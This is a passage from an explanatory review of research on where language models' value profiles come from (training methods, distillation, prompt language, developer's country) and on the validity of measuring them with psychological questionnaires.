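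- SimPO is a variant that largely stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. Support rose by 0.15.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model to score answers, and penalises the language model for moving far from where it started. Support did not change.

Two developers could train the same model on the same preferences, one using DPO and the other PPO, and get different value profiles. The part of the profile that depends on this choice is a modelling artefact, because it doesn't reflect a difference in any community's opinions.

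### How a majority in the data becomes a larger majority in the answers

Training can also change the proportions in which a model expresses the opinions in its training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups give opposite kinds of answer. They compared Democrats with Republicans, people with more education with those with less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They wrote 25 versions of each of half of the questions, then gave a share p of these examples one group's majority answer and the rest the other group's. They trained three small models on each mix, with p ranging from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

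They measured the result with an agreement score,

Agr(p) = n₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer and n₂ the number on which it gives the second group's. The amplification score is how far the agreement goes beyond the mix:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p, if p is above 0.5;
Amp(p) = p − Agr(p), if p is below 0.5.

In an invented example, 70 per cent of the training examples carry the Democratic answer and 30 per cent the Republican one. When asked 100 questions, the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 81, the Republican answer to 9, and some other answer to 10. The agreement score excludes those last 10, so it is 81 ÷ 90 = 0.90, and the amplification is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

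The actual results were similar. One Llama model had an agreement score of 0.72 after training on answers of which 60 per cent came from Democrats, and another scored 0.97 after training on answers of which 80 per cent came from graduates. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the average amplification was between 13 and 17 points for every model and pair of groups.

Some of this comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues recorded only the option each model rated most probable. A model that had learned the 70/30 mix perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 on every question, so its agreement score would be 1.00. If the software sampled answers according to their probabilities, the same model would return 70/30.

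Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it. That check is not decisive, because the second score compares the model's probabilities with the groups' actual survey answers, which are close together on many questions. Suppose 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans choose an option. A model that gives the option a probability of 0.70 gets the highest possible score for leaning Democratic, even though it has copied its training mix exactly.

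The models' confidence is better evidence that training itself strengthens their opinions. After supervised fine-tuning on an evenly divided corpus, confidence was appropriately low. When DPO followed, the models favoured one answer to each question fairly strongly, with confidence of about 0.7 on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty), even though their training examples were still evenly divided.

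The choice of training method mattered more than the model or the groups. Amplification was weakest when DPO came second and a method called GRPO came last. In GRPO, the model produces several answers to a question, and training favours those that score above average. If all the answers are the same, none scores above average and the model has little to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO had already made a few answers so probable that the models rarely produced others.

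The models amplified the imbalance in the training data on the half of the questions that training had covered. On the other half, they still leaned towards the dominant group, but usually by less than its share of the data would suggest. A model taught Democratic answers on some issues might have learned enough about Democrats to predict their answers on others.

When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of training usually reversed too, so that models trained on more Democratic answers gave more Republican ones. The models had learned, at least in part, which number to give rather than which opinion to express. Training changed their answers either way, but it is doubtful how far the result counts as a political value.

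### Why reasoning reduced the effect

To teach the models to write out some reasoning before answering, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a short justification for each group's answer to each question and included these in the training examples. When the models reasoned this way, their agreement scores stayed close to the training mix.

They did not establish why this helped. For models whose training ended with DPO, they suggest that reasoning had already made the final answers almost certain, so DPO could add little certainty. A more general explanation might be that reasoning replaces one choice with many. A model that answers directly compares the options once and nearly always picks the more common opinion. A model that reasons first chooses one word after another, and the details of a question can lead it into either group's kind of argument, which then determines its answer. Over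 100 questions, about 70 arguments might go one way and 30 the other. This would fit the models' near-certainty after reasoning, but nobody has tested it.

Reasoning did not remove the lean itself. A model trained on answers that were 70 per cent Democratic still gave Democratic answers more often than not.

### The same profile, with a different history

Developers often train a model in several rounds, and Liu and colleagues found that the effects of early rounds can persist through later ones. They took Llama models that leaned toward one party to different degrees and tried to bring them back to the middle. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a nearly balanced corpus did this however strong the lean was. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to correct a strong lean, and some models that went through GRPO never reached the middle with any mix of opinions.

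Models with similar final scores can also differ in how firmly they keep to their answers. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore the question and give the other party's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two rounds, those that had leaned that way since the first round switched their answers on 14 per cent of the relevant questions, compared with 39 per cent for those that had started out neutral. A value profile taken at the end of training would not have distinguished the two groups.

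### Rules that developers write down

The stages described so far can give a model values that nobody chose. Developers also state publicly how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's first published constitution for Claude, from 2023, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and included some principles favouring answers that people outside the West would be less likely to find offensive. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wanted its models to answer moral questions by setting out laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, generally without taking a side. But the models should clearly call violations of fundamental human rights wrong.

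A rule like OpenAI's would affect some survey items much more than others. A model that followed it would avoid taking a side on divorce but firmly condemn wife-beating, and a researcher who averaged the two answers might report that the model has moderately liberal values.

The documents are good evidence of what the companies intended but weaker evidence of what they achieved, since Murray-Rust and colleagues reported that models commonly fail to follow their constitutions. Many people also condemn wife-beating and avoid arguing about divorce with strangers, so a model could learn the same pattern from its corpus. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the corpus, a developer would have to train one copy of the model with the rule and one without it, and publish both profiles.

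A value that comes from a written rule may still have begun as a norm. People from many countries wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a company that copies a principle from it is passing on a standard that others already held. In this case, at least, there is a record of how the norm reached the model.

### Values that come from another model

Developers often train a smaller model, the student, on answers written by a larger one, the teacher. Liu and colleagues tested whether values pass from teacher to student when the answers have nothing to do with values. They took pairs of teachers that leaned towards opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained students to reproduce the answers.

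On average, students leaned slightly towards the same group as their teacher, which is surprising because they learned from mathematics problems. The teachers' agreement scores were 62.8 points apart on the questions from their own training, and the students' were between 1.5 and 5.6 points apart, depending on the student model. The students therefore inherited less than a tenth of the difference.

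The experiment does not show what carried the values. One candidate is the teachers' habit of choosing certain option numbers, because on the common-sense questions some teachers chose "1" 13 per cent of the time and others up to 95 per cent. But the values also passed through the general-knowledge questions, whose options had letters, and the mathematics problems, which had no options.

Models learn values much more strongly when the answers they are trained on express opinions. The chatbot in the WildChat conversations was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers or decline to answer, and Bhatia and colleagues think this is why the dataset is so neutral. If they are right, the Llama and Qwen models that became neutral on immigration learned this from a competitor's product, and their neutrality reflects OpenAI's decisions about how a chatbot should talk rather than the views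 of any country's population.

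## Do the prompt's language and the developer's country bring their culture's values with them?

The cultural reading makes two predictions that we can test on a finished model. If a model learned its values from communities, a question in Hindi should bring out the values of Hindi speakers, and a Chinese company's model should answer more like Chinese people than an American company's model does. In both cases, the answers have to move towards those of the people in question, not just change.

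### Answers that change with the language

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, examined XLM-R, one of the three models that Arora and colleagues tested the same year. They looked for a direction in the model's internal space, as Reblitz-Richardson later did with the OLMo models, in this case the one along which good and bad actions differed most. A phrase's position along that direction was its moral score, from about −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The scores in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German each correlated well with one set of human ratings, at 0.74 to 0.86.

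Some differences between languages had nothing to do with culture. XLM-R scored "Pure poison" at −0.69 in English but the German equivalent, "Pures Gift", at 0.65, probably because it processed "Gift" (poison) as the English word "gift". In Czech, it rated any sentence that mentioned a crowbar as very good.

When Hämmerl and colleagues scored statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the model's profiles did not match the average profiles of people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China. The human samples were a poor standard, though, because they came mostly from universities and leaned left. The results also weakly suggest that English influences other languages when they share a model, since German and English scores correlated at 0.95 within XLM-R and at 0.89 between separate German and English models.

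*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 13 newer open models and six languages. One of its four collections of dilemmas, UNIMORAL, includes judgements from speakers of each language, so a model that adopted local values should do about equally well in all six. On a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

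A low score in Hindi could mean that the models applied foreign values, or just that they read Hindi badly. A collection of Chinese dilemmas with Chinese annotators' judgements helps a little to separate these explanations. The models scored highest on it in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Models read Chinese well, so if prompting in a language made them apply its speakers' values, they should have scored clearly highest in Chinese.

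The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. In an analysis of one model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B, reasoning about consequences was most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was. Farid and colleagues also tried to predict the models' choices from the moral-foundations scores of the people who had judged the UNIMORAL dilemmas. None of the foundations had a significant effect in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and care had no significant effect in any language. This counts against the prediction only if the scores predict people's own choices, and such scores often do so only weakly.

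The researchers also searched the training data of another open model, OLMo-2-32B, for exact phrases from its answers. Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the answer (89 per cent for Chinese and 85 per cent for Spanish). The researchers infer that a model can draw on local texts without adopting local moral ideas. But the match in language largely follows from the method, because a Chinese phrase can only match a page that contains Chinese. Only about 3 per cent of the words in the English answers belonged to matching passages, so the search doesn't establish where the judgements came from.

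### One language, many countries

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared languages with many more populations. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, 13 questions about what is justifiable, from bribery to divorce. They used the original surveys' wording in the languages of about 90 countries and territories, and asked each question ten times. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews.

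The model's answers differed considerably between languages, but languages with similar answers didn't belong to the same families. The answers matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Compared with the surveys, the model's answers showed smaller differences between Western countries and the rest and, if anything, slightly larger differences within each group.

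The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging almost totally in every language, and more harshly than people do. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex instead clustered around the values of Western countries. Vicario and colleagues describe the model as stricter than people elsewhere on these questions, but Western values are more accepting, so answers close to them should be more lenient. The direction of the error is therefore unclear.

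Political violence is the most informative case. People reject it nearly everywhere, so a model has little cultural variation to reproduce. But GPT-4o-mini's answers ranged from rejection to past the middle of the scale, depending on the prompt's language. A researcher who looked only at the model would have seen a large cultural difference that does not appear in the surveys.

Part of the mismatch was unavoidable. Argentina, Chile and Mexico were all compared with the model's Spanish answers, and Egypt, Iraq and Morocco with its Arabic ones. The model could not distinguish countries that share a language, however much it had learned about each. Even if values follow language, an Egyptian who writes in Arabic might get Egyptian values, Moroccan values or a mixture.

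### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

A model that receives a dilemma in Chinese normally also reasons in Chinese, so if its verdict differs from the one it gives in English, either the input language or the reasoning language could be responsible. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two effects by also having models reason in Chinese about English dilemmas, and vice versa. The study used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine models completed all four combinations of input and reasoning language.

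In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and sided with them when it reasoned in Chinese, whichever language the story was in.

On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language the models reasoned in shifted the share of verdicts that blamed the writer by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5. The results for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same. The average for reasoning language is considerably higher because of Baidu's Ernie, whose share shifted by more than 20 points.

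A count of the individual verdicts that changed gives a different impression. By that measure the two languages mattered about equally on the Reddit dilemmas, and on the Chinese ones the story's language mattered more for four of the nine models. Both results can be true, as an invented example shows:

| Change made to 100 dilemmas | Blame to no blame | No blame to blame | Verdicts changed | Fall in the blame rate |
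|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the story | 11 | 8 | 19 | 3 points |
| Language of the reasoning | 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 points |

Changing the story's language overturns more verdicts, but most of the changes cancel out. Changing the reasoning language pushes more consistently in one direction.

Verdicts mostly shifted towards leniency when everything was in Chinese, but it is doubtful that this leniency is a Chinese value. The models already blamed people less often than the human judges of either collection did. On the Chinese dilemmas, switching to Chinese moved most models further from the verdicts of the Chinese annotators, who had assigned blame in half of the cases. The models also wrote shorter reasoning in Chinese, which tended to accompany lenient verdicts anyway.

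Li and colleagues got the model to reason in Chinese by telling it "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". This instruction assigns a persona as well as a language, so the persona may account for part of the result. What the models treated as important changed much less than how readily they blamed people.

### Do languages carry their speakers' experience of institutions?

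Most studies of language compare models' answers with available surveys and look for a pattern afterwards. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) started by proposing a way that language could affect a model's moral judgements. Paying a policeman to drop a charge is plainly wrong where courts and officials are honest, but where they are corrupt, people may regard it as a sensible way to cope, and say so over generations of conversation and writing. A model that learned from their language might judge bribery more leniently in that language, without judging lies between friends any differently.

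Powdthavee tested this in two studies with nine languages and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. He preregistered both, recording his hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. He used three published indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom to measure the institutional distance between each pair of languages. On the corruption index, where a higher score means less corruption, the languages ranged from Danish (89) to Bengali (23).

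In the first study, the models rated how acceptable actions were from 1 to 5. Fifteen scenarios involved failing institutions, and nine concerned private matters, such as pretending to be ill to avoid a friend's party. Powdthavee used 48,128 ratings to calculate how much each scenario's average rating varied between languages. The typical variation was 0.188 for the institutional scenarios, slightly less than the 0.200 for the private ones, although he had predicted it would be larger. Language accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in all the ratings.

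He suspected that the scenarios had made the corruption too obvious, and that post-training might therefore have produced the same cautious answer in every language, hiding what the model had learned from each. So the second study added ambiguous versions. In one scenario, a policeman falsely accuses a driver. In the explicit version, the driver knows that contesting such charges rarely succeeds, while in the ambiguous version the driver knows only that some people succeed and others don't.

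The results are mixed. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally require it to be below 0.05.

| Question in the second study | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do languages differ more on ambiguous than on explicit scenarios? | Main planned test | p = 0.086 |
| On ambiguous scenarios, do the differences grow with institutional distance? | Planned | r = 0.158, p = 0.206 |
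| Is that link stronger for ambiguous than for explicit scenarios? | Planned | p = 0.036 |
| Do languages differ more on ambiguous than on private scenarios? | Planned, secondary | p = 0.007 |
| Do the differences grow with institutional distance if Chinese is left out? | Exploratory | r = 0.517, p = 0.033 |

Powdthavee concludes that languages may carry traces of institutional experience, which explicit wording suppresses. His best evidence for suppression is that languages differed significantly more on ambiguous scenarios than on private ones, but not significantly more on explicit scenarios than on private ones (p = 0.142). That doesn't establish that languages differed more on ambiguous scenarios than on explicit ones, and the direct test of that difference did not reach significance. The ambiguous stories also kept most of what might make a model respond cautiously, since the policeman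 still suggests a payment.

The secondary result also has more ordinary explanations. The models rated the private wrongs as less acceptable, and ratings near the bottom of a scale have less room to differ. Each ambiguous scenario also had only one translation per language, while the others had two. Averaging two translations can cancel out quirks of wording, which would otherwise count as differences between languages.

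The planned test with p = 0.036 compares a correlation of 0.158 for ambiguous scenarios with one of −0.277 for explicit scenarios, so most of the difference comes from the negative correlation. The same kind of explicit scenario gave a correlation of 0.376 in the first study, and a figure that varies this much between two studies is a poor baseline. The test also treats the 36 pairs of languages as independent observations, although they come from only nine languages, each of which appears in eight pairs. Powdthavee had planned to correct for running several tests but did not. The simplest correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017.

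The case then depends on leaving out Chinese. Powdthavee did this after seeing that Chinese answers were very close to Danish ones, despite a large institutional distance, and far from Hindi ones, despite a small one. He treats these as two anomalies in opposite directions, which chance would be unlikely to produce. But answers in Hindi were the most permissive and those in Danish among the strictest, so any language that resembled Danish would also differ from Hindi, and the two anomalies are really one.

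Powdthavee gives reasons for excluding Chinese, including Western influence on models' Chinese answers, and says the result without Chinese needs a new preregistered test. The exclusion is still a problem for the theory. Chinese has far more text than Bengali or Swahili, and most of its speakers live under one set of institutions. If experience of institutions passes into models through language, Chinese should be one of the languages where this is easiest to detect.

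So the two studies support the weaker claim that models' judgements of some dilemmas vary a little with the prompt's language. The link to institutions is an untested hypothesis suggested by the data. Even if a new study confirmed the correlation, Danish and Japanese speakers also differ from Hindi and Bengali speakers in wealth, religion and how much text they have put online, and any of these differences could explain the correlation.

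### Chinese models and American answers

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of models by developer's country in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about what is justifiable, 20 times in each condition. They also had human answers to the questionnaire from about 500 people per country, and to the survey from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans.

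The similarity between a model and a person was the cosine between their ratings, after correcting for each one's general tendency to rate high or low. A cosine of 1 means the same pattern of ratings, and 0 means the ratings are unrelated.

Every model resembled the Americans more than it resembled the Chinese. On the survey questions, the average gap in similarity was 0.30, and a model's Chinese origin reduced it by only 0.03. On the moral foundations, origin made no detectable difference. These gaps remained even though the researchers compared Chinese people with the models' answers in Chinese, and Americans with the answers in English.

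They also varied the language and the persona separately. As predicted, similarity on the survey questions rose consistently, by 0.042 on average when the language matched the people's nationality and by 0.038 when the persona did. Language and persona therefore bring some of a culture's values with them, but not enough to make a Chinese model with a Chinese persona answer more like Chinese people than like Americans.

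A few topics account for much of the gap. Americans and models rated statements about care highest, while Chinese people rated them only average. Leaving out care reduced the gap on the moral foundations by about a third. On the survey, the models' and Americans' answers were more accepting than Chinese people's of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment and claiming government benefits dishonestly.

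The measure may be biased towards the Americans, because on the moral foundations even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This could happen if the Americans agreed more with one another, since a group whose members agree is easier to resemble. But Haslett and colleagues found that the answers of each of the 20 models leaned towards the Americans by considerably more than the average Chinese answers did. Refusals matter more for the survey, where five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, declined questions such as the one on abortion, so the main comparison excludes them.

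The reasons Chinese models answer like Americans are speculative, because the companies don't publish their training data. Haslett and colleagues mention that about half of the text on the web is in English, and that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. They also suspect that training models to be harmless raises their ratings for care. Training on OpenAI's answers or for harmlessness would make the resemblance at least partly a modelling artefact. A Chinese developer who uses a standard method to train a harmless assistant may get a moral profile that looks American without drawing on what Americans think.

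### How models can still reflect their creators

A well-known result seems to contradict this. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East about 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. To elicit opinions indirectly, they had each model respond to a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", then judge, in a new conversation, how favourably the writer of that description regarded Snowden.

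The researchers had labelled each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each label. Western models gave relatively positive ratings to advocates of equality, minority groups and human rights, while Russian models did so for people who favoured Russia or the Soviet Union. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists more highly than the Chinese models did, and the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

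The two findings are compatible because Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another, whereas Haslett and colleagues compared models with people. Suppose that on some scale Americans average 70 and Chinese people 30, while American models average 72 and Chinese models 62. The Chinese models differ from the American ones in the direction one would expect from their origin, but they are still closer to the American public (8 points away) than to the Chinese public (32 points away).

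The subjects also differ. A government that regulates its country's models has strong reasons to care how they describe dissidents, and perhaps weaker reasons to care how they rate casual sex. Chinese state media in the training data could similarly affect how models describe political figures. Haslett and colleagues had no Chinese answers to the World Values Survey questions on political regimes, where such influence would be most likely to appear.

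Powdthavee's second study contains a small test of this explanation. In Chinese, DeepSeek judged actions in the institutional scenarios more strictly than four Western models did, but its judgments of the private scenarios did not clearly differ from theirs. In English, the difference on the institutional scenarios was much smaller and not significant. This pattern fits a restriction on sensitive political topics in Chinese better than it fits a general Chinese moral outlook. The first study fits this explanation less well, because DeepSeek was also more lenient than the Western models about private wrongs.

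The title of Buyl and colleagues' paper goes beyond the evidence, because nobody surveyed the creators. A difference between Chinese and American models might come from the engineers' convictions, the law, or the text available in each language. Only the engineers' convictions would be the creators' ideology, and none of the three has to match the values of the wider public. The most distinctive group, from Arab countries, contained only two models, both fairly small.

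One study does report that American and Chinese models differ from each other much as Americans and Chinese people do. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from a debating website, such as that governments should ban unpaid internships. They scored the answers on Hofstede's six dimensions and found the resemblance on all six.

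For this comparison, however, the researchers kept only the statements on which the two pairs disagreed. If two groups differ by 2 points on 10 statements out of 100 and agree on the rest, they differ by 0.2 points overall, but by 2 on the disagreements alone. This selection can make a slight difference look like a cultural divide, though it doesn't reverse the difference's direction. When Negru and colleagues used all the statements, Qwen still fitted the Chinese pattern, but DeepSeek looked American in its attitude to unequal power and was the most indulgent of the four. Models from two companies in the same country thus differed on traits that were supposed to be national. The prompt's language made no significant difference in most comparisons.

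### A culture of machines?

If values don't reliably follow either language or country, one response is to stop looking for human cultures in models. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* argues that models have a "machine culture" of their own, which arises from mixing many cultures' texts and from post-training. The researchers tested American and Chinese systems with English and Chinese prompts, and collected 100 responses from each of the four combinations on eight tasks.

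One task is to choose which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. East Asians more often pair things by relationship (the seagull and the sky), and Americans by category (the seagull and the dog). The models showed the opposite pattern, with OpenAI's GPT-4o favouring relationships more than Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did, and ERNIE favouring them more in English than in Chinese.

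Other results matched the pattern seen in people. When prompted in Chinese, the models were slightly more likely to attribute an employee's lateness to collective causes. When the researchers asked for pictures of success, the Chinese image generator produced 41 that showed calm, positive feelings and the American one produced 2. People in the two regions differ in the same way in what they prefer.

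In one example, the researchers asked the models how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions. In English, ERNIE gave calm, positive feelings the maximum rating of 5 in all 100 runs. The researchers attribute this to post-training, which they think has given models the manner of a relentlessly positive service worker. They call this manner a camouflage that may hide cultural tendencies.

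This thesis is hard to test against the alternatives. Answers that match neither Americans' nor Chinese people's could come from a distinct machine culture, but they could also come from unstable measurement or a tendency to choose high ratings. A culture would at least require regularities that recur across models and tasks, and here the same systems' answers resembled those of East Asians on one task and those of Americans on the next.

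The study also cannot separate differences between countries from differences between companies. Each task compared one American system with one Chinese system, from OpenAI and Baidu, and the 100 runs don't show how models from other companies in those countries would respond. The tasks concern perception, explanation and emotion, so the results don't show how a model would answer a moral question. For example, whether a model groups a seagull with the sky doesn't indicate whether it would say that adult children must support their parents.

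## What may a researcher conclude from a value profile?

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly and compare it with a test score, so they developed standards for judging what a score shows about anything outside the test. Those standards also apply to a language model's value profile.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call an attribute of this kind a construct. Researchers suppose that people have it and that it affects their test scores. In one example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A psychologist who only wants to predict sweating needs only this correlation, but one who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. The anxiety interpretation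 would have more support if the scores also correlated with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, but not with the students' career aims. A test has construct validity to the extent that such evidence supports the interpretation of its scores.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term nomological network for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. A researcher can test the claim that a model has traditional values only if the network yields predictions. It might predict, for example, that the model will advise users to defer to their parents and that its score will stay the same when the answer options are reordered.

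They also discuss coaching. A higher test score after coaching is valid if the pupil's schoolwork improves too, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of ability. Fine-tuning raises the same problem. It had partly taught Liu and colleagues' models which option number to give, and so had coached them for one version of the test.

Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. A questionnaire that is valid for comparing Egyptians with Swedes may therefore be invalid for comparing a language model with either. Messick describes two main threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the construct, or something irrelevant may also affect its scores. A value profile can have both faults, since most questionnaires leave out what people expect of one another, and the order of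 the answer options affects the scores. Messick's examples of irrelevant influences include a reading passage that some pupils already know. Published survey results in a training corpus could help a model in the same way.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computer systems. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so a person who commits a crime and escapes arrest does not count. Researchers make a similar substitution when they treat a national survey average as a community's norm. Jacobs and Wallach add that many disputes about how to measure fairness are disputes about what fairness is. Likewise, two teams may disagree about whether a model has Japanese values because they disagree about what makes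 a value Japanese.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral foundations, are valid for 17 models. The researchers compared the models' scores with their behaviour in realistic tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters, and advising on moral dilemmas. The models' answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the questions, but much less so when they reversed the options. Scores on different tests were related much as they are in people, but none of the tests predicted behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism, models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire even tended to show more prejudice in the task.

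Seventeen models make a small sample, and the measures of behaviour have faults of their own. For example, GPT-4o judged which moral foundations the advice supported. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, a disagreement between two measures doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. Researchers also can't assume that the questionnaires work well in people. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

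### Six claims and the evidence for them

Researchers use value profiles to support claims that need very different evidence. The table lists six of these claims, roughly from weakest to strongest. G stands for any group of people.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model gave these answers. | The model's version, the exact prompts and settings, and all the answers, including refusals |
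| The model tends to give such answers. | Similar results with other wordings, option orders and roles, and in free text |
| The model's profile resembles G's. | Answers from a suitable sample of G and of several other groups, to questions that mean the same to people and to the model |
| G's texts caused the resemblance. | A comparison of models trained with and without those texts, or with altered versions of them |
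| The profile is evidence of G's values. | Reason to think that the profile would be different if G's values were, and a check against what members think and expect of one another |
| The model may stand in for G. | Accurate answers to new questions, for G's subgroups as well as its average, and members' consent if the model is to speak for them |

A stronger claim can be true even when a weaker one is false. For example, the profile of a model trained on old sermons is some evidence of the values of a village whose people grew up with the same sermons, even though the village's own texts had no influence on the model. So a researcher needs evidence for the particular claim they make, and evidence for the claims above it in the table may not help.

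Many papers are too vague to place in the table. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. The papers often didn't make clear whether they were about values, moral judgements or norms, and many didn't specify whose. When annotators labelled each paper's alignment target, the most common label was "underspecified".

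### Rewriting "the model holds Western values"

A researcher who writes that a model "holds Western values" is claiming much more than a similarity. "Holds" suggests a stable commitment, or even that the model belongs to a community. "Western" covers hundreds of millions of people who disagree about abortion and guns. "Values" might refer to moral judgements or to preferences about what a boss should be like.

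The comparison by Haslett and colleagues is among the best evidence for a sentence like this. An accurate version would be: "On 19 questions about what is justifiable, 15 American and Chinese models gave ratings closer to those of an American sample than to those of a Chinese sample, even when the models were asked and answered in Chinese." This describes a resemblance but not its cause, and it leaves open whether the models' ratings would be even closer to those of Swedes or Brazilians.

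A claim that a model holds a particular country's values would also have to be true of its answers to single questions. Johnson compared the answers of Google's PaLM with those of people in many countries on whether they would object to homosexual neighbours. PaLM's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. A researcher who had asked only that question might have concluded that PaLM holds Russian values, although an American company built it.

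A researcher would need a training experiment to conclude that American texts caused the resemblance. Bhatia and colleagues ran this kind of experiment and traced a difference between two models' value profiles to their fine-tuning data.

### Right answers for the right reasons

A model may not have learned a community's norms even if all its answers match the community's. "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) addresses a related problem by distinguishing moral performance from moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

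Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence, the first of which they call the facsimile problem. A model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data, which contain the standard test questions and much commentary on them. They therefore recommend questions that are unlikely to be in the training data, including some designed to mislead a model that predicts what the user wants to hear.

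The second obstacle is that a moral case has many details, only some of which matter to the judgement. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A tester can change one detail at a time and see whether the model's answer changes only when it should. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method, checking whether a model still picks out the same moral features of a case after changes that shouldn't matter.

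This is a better test than a single answer of whether a model has learned a norm, because knowing a norm includes knowing when it applies.

The third obstacle is pluralism, which the two accounts of the roadmap explain differently. UAB Reporter emphasises that morality varies between cultures and areas of life, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* emphasises that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. Cultural variation makes it harder to test models by changing details, because communities disagree about which details matter. The day of the week, for example, rarely affects whether a lie is wrong, but it does affect whether an observant Jew may open a shop. Testers therefore can't list the irrelevant details without consulting the community. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing culturally specific tests may require a global initiative.

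How morally competent models appear depends heavily on the test. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested whether models notice the morally relevant facts of a case. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that the models, all from 2025 or earlier, generally did better than non-expert people on standard ethical stories, but several did significantly worse when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. According to Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person.

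Low scores can be measurement artefacts too. RIET Lab tested whether twelve leading models could apply a moral principle to a case. Follow-up experiments suggested that much of the models' poor performance came from the output format and how the task was framed.

### What better methods would fix

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence. Three-quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, but only 41 per cent tested whether the verdicts were consistent, and 48 per cent asked the models for reasons. Several proposals would improve these evaluations, each by addressing a different weakness.

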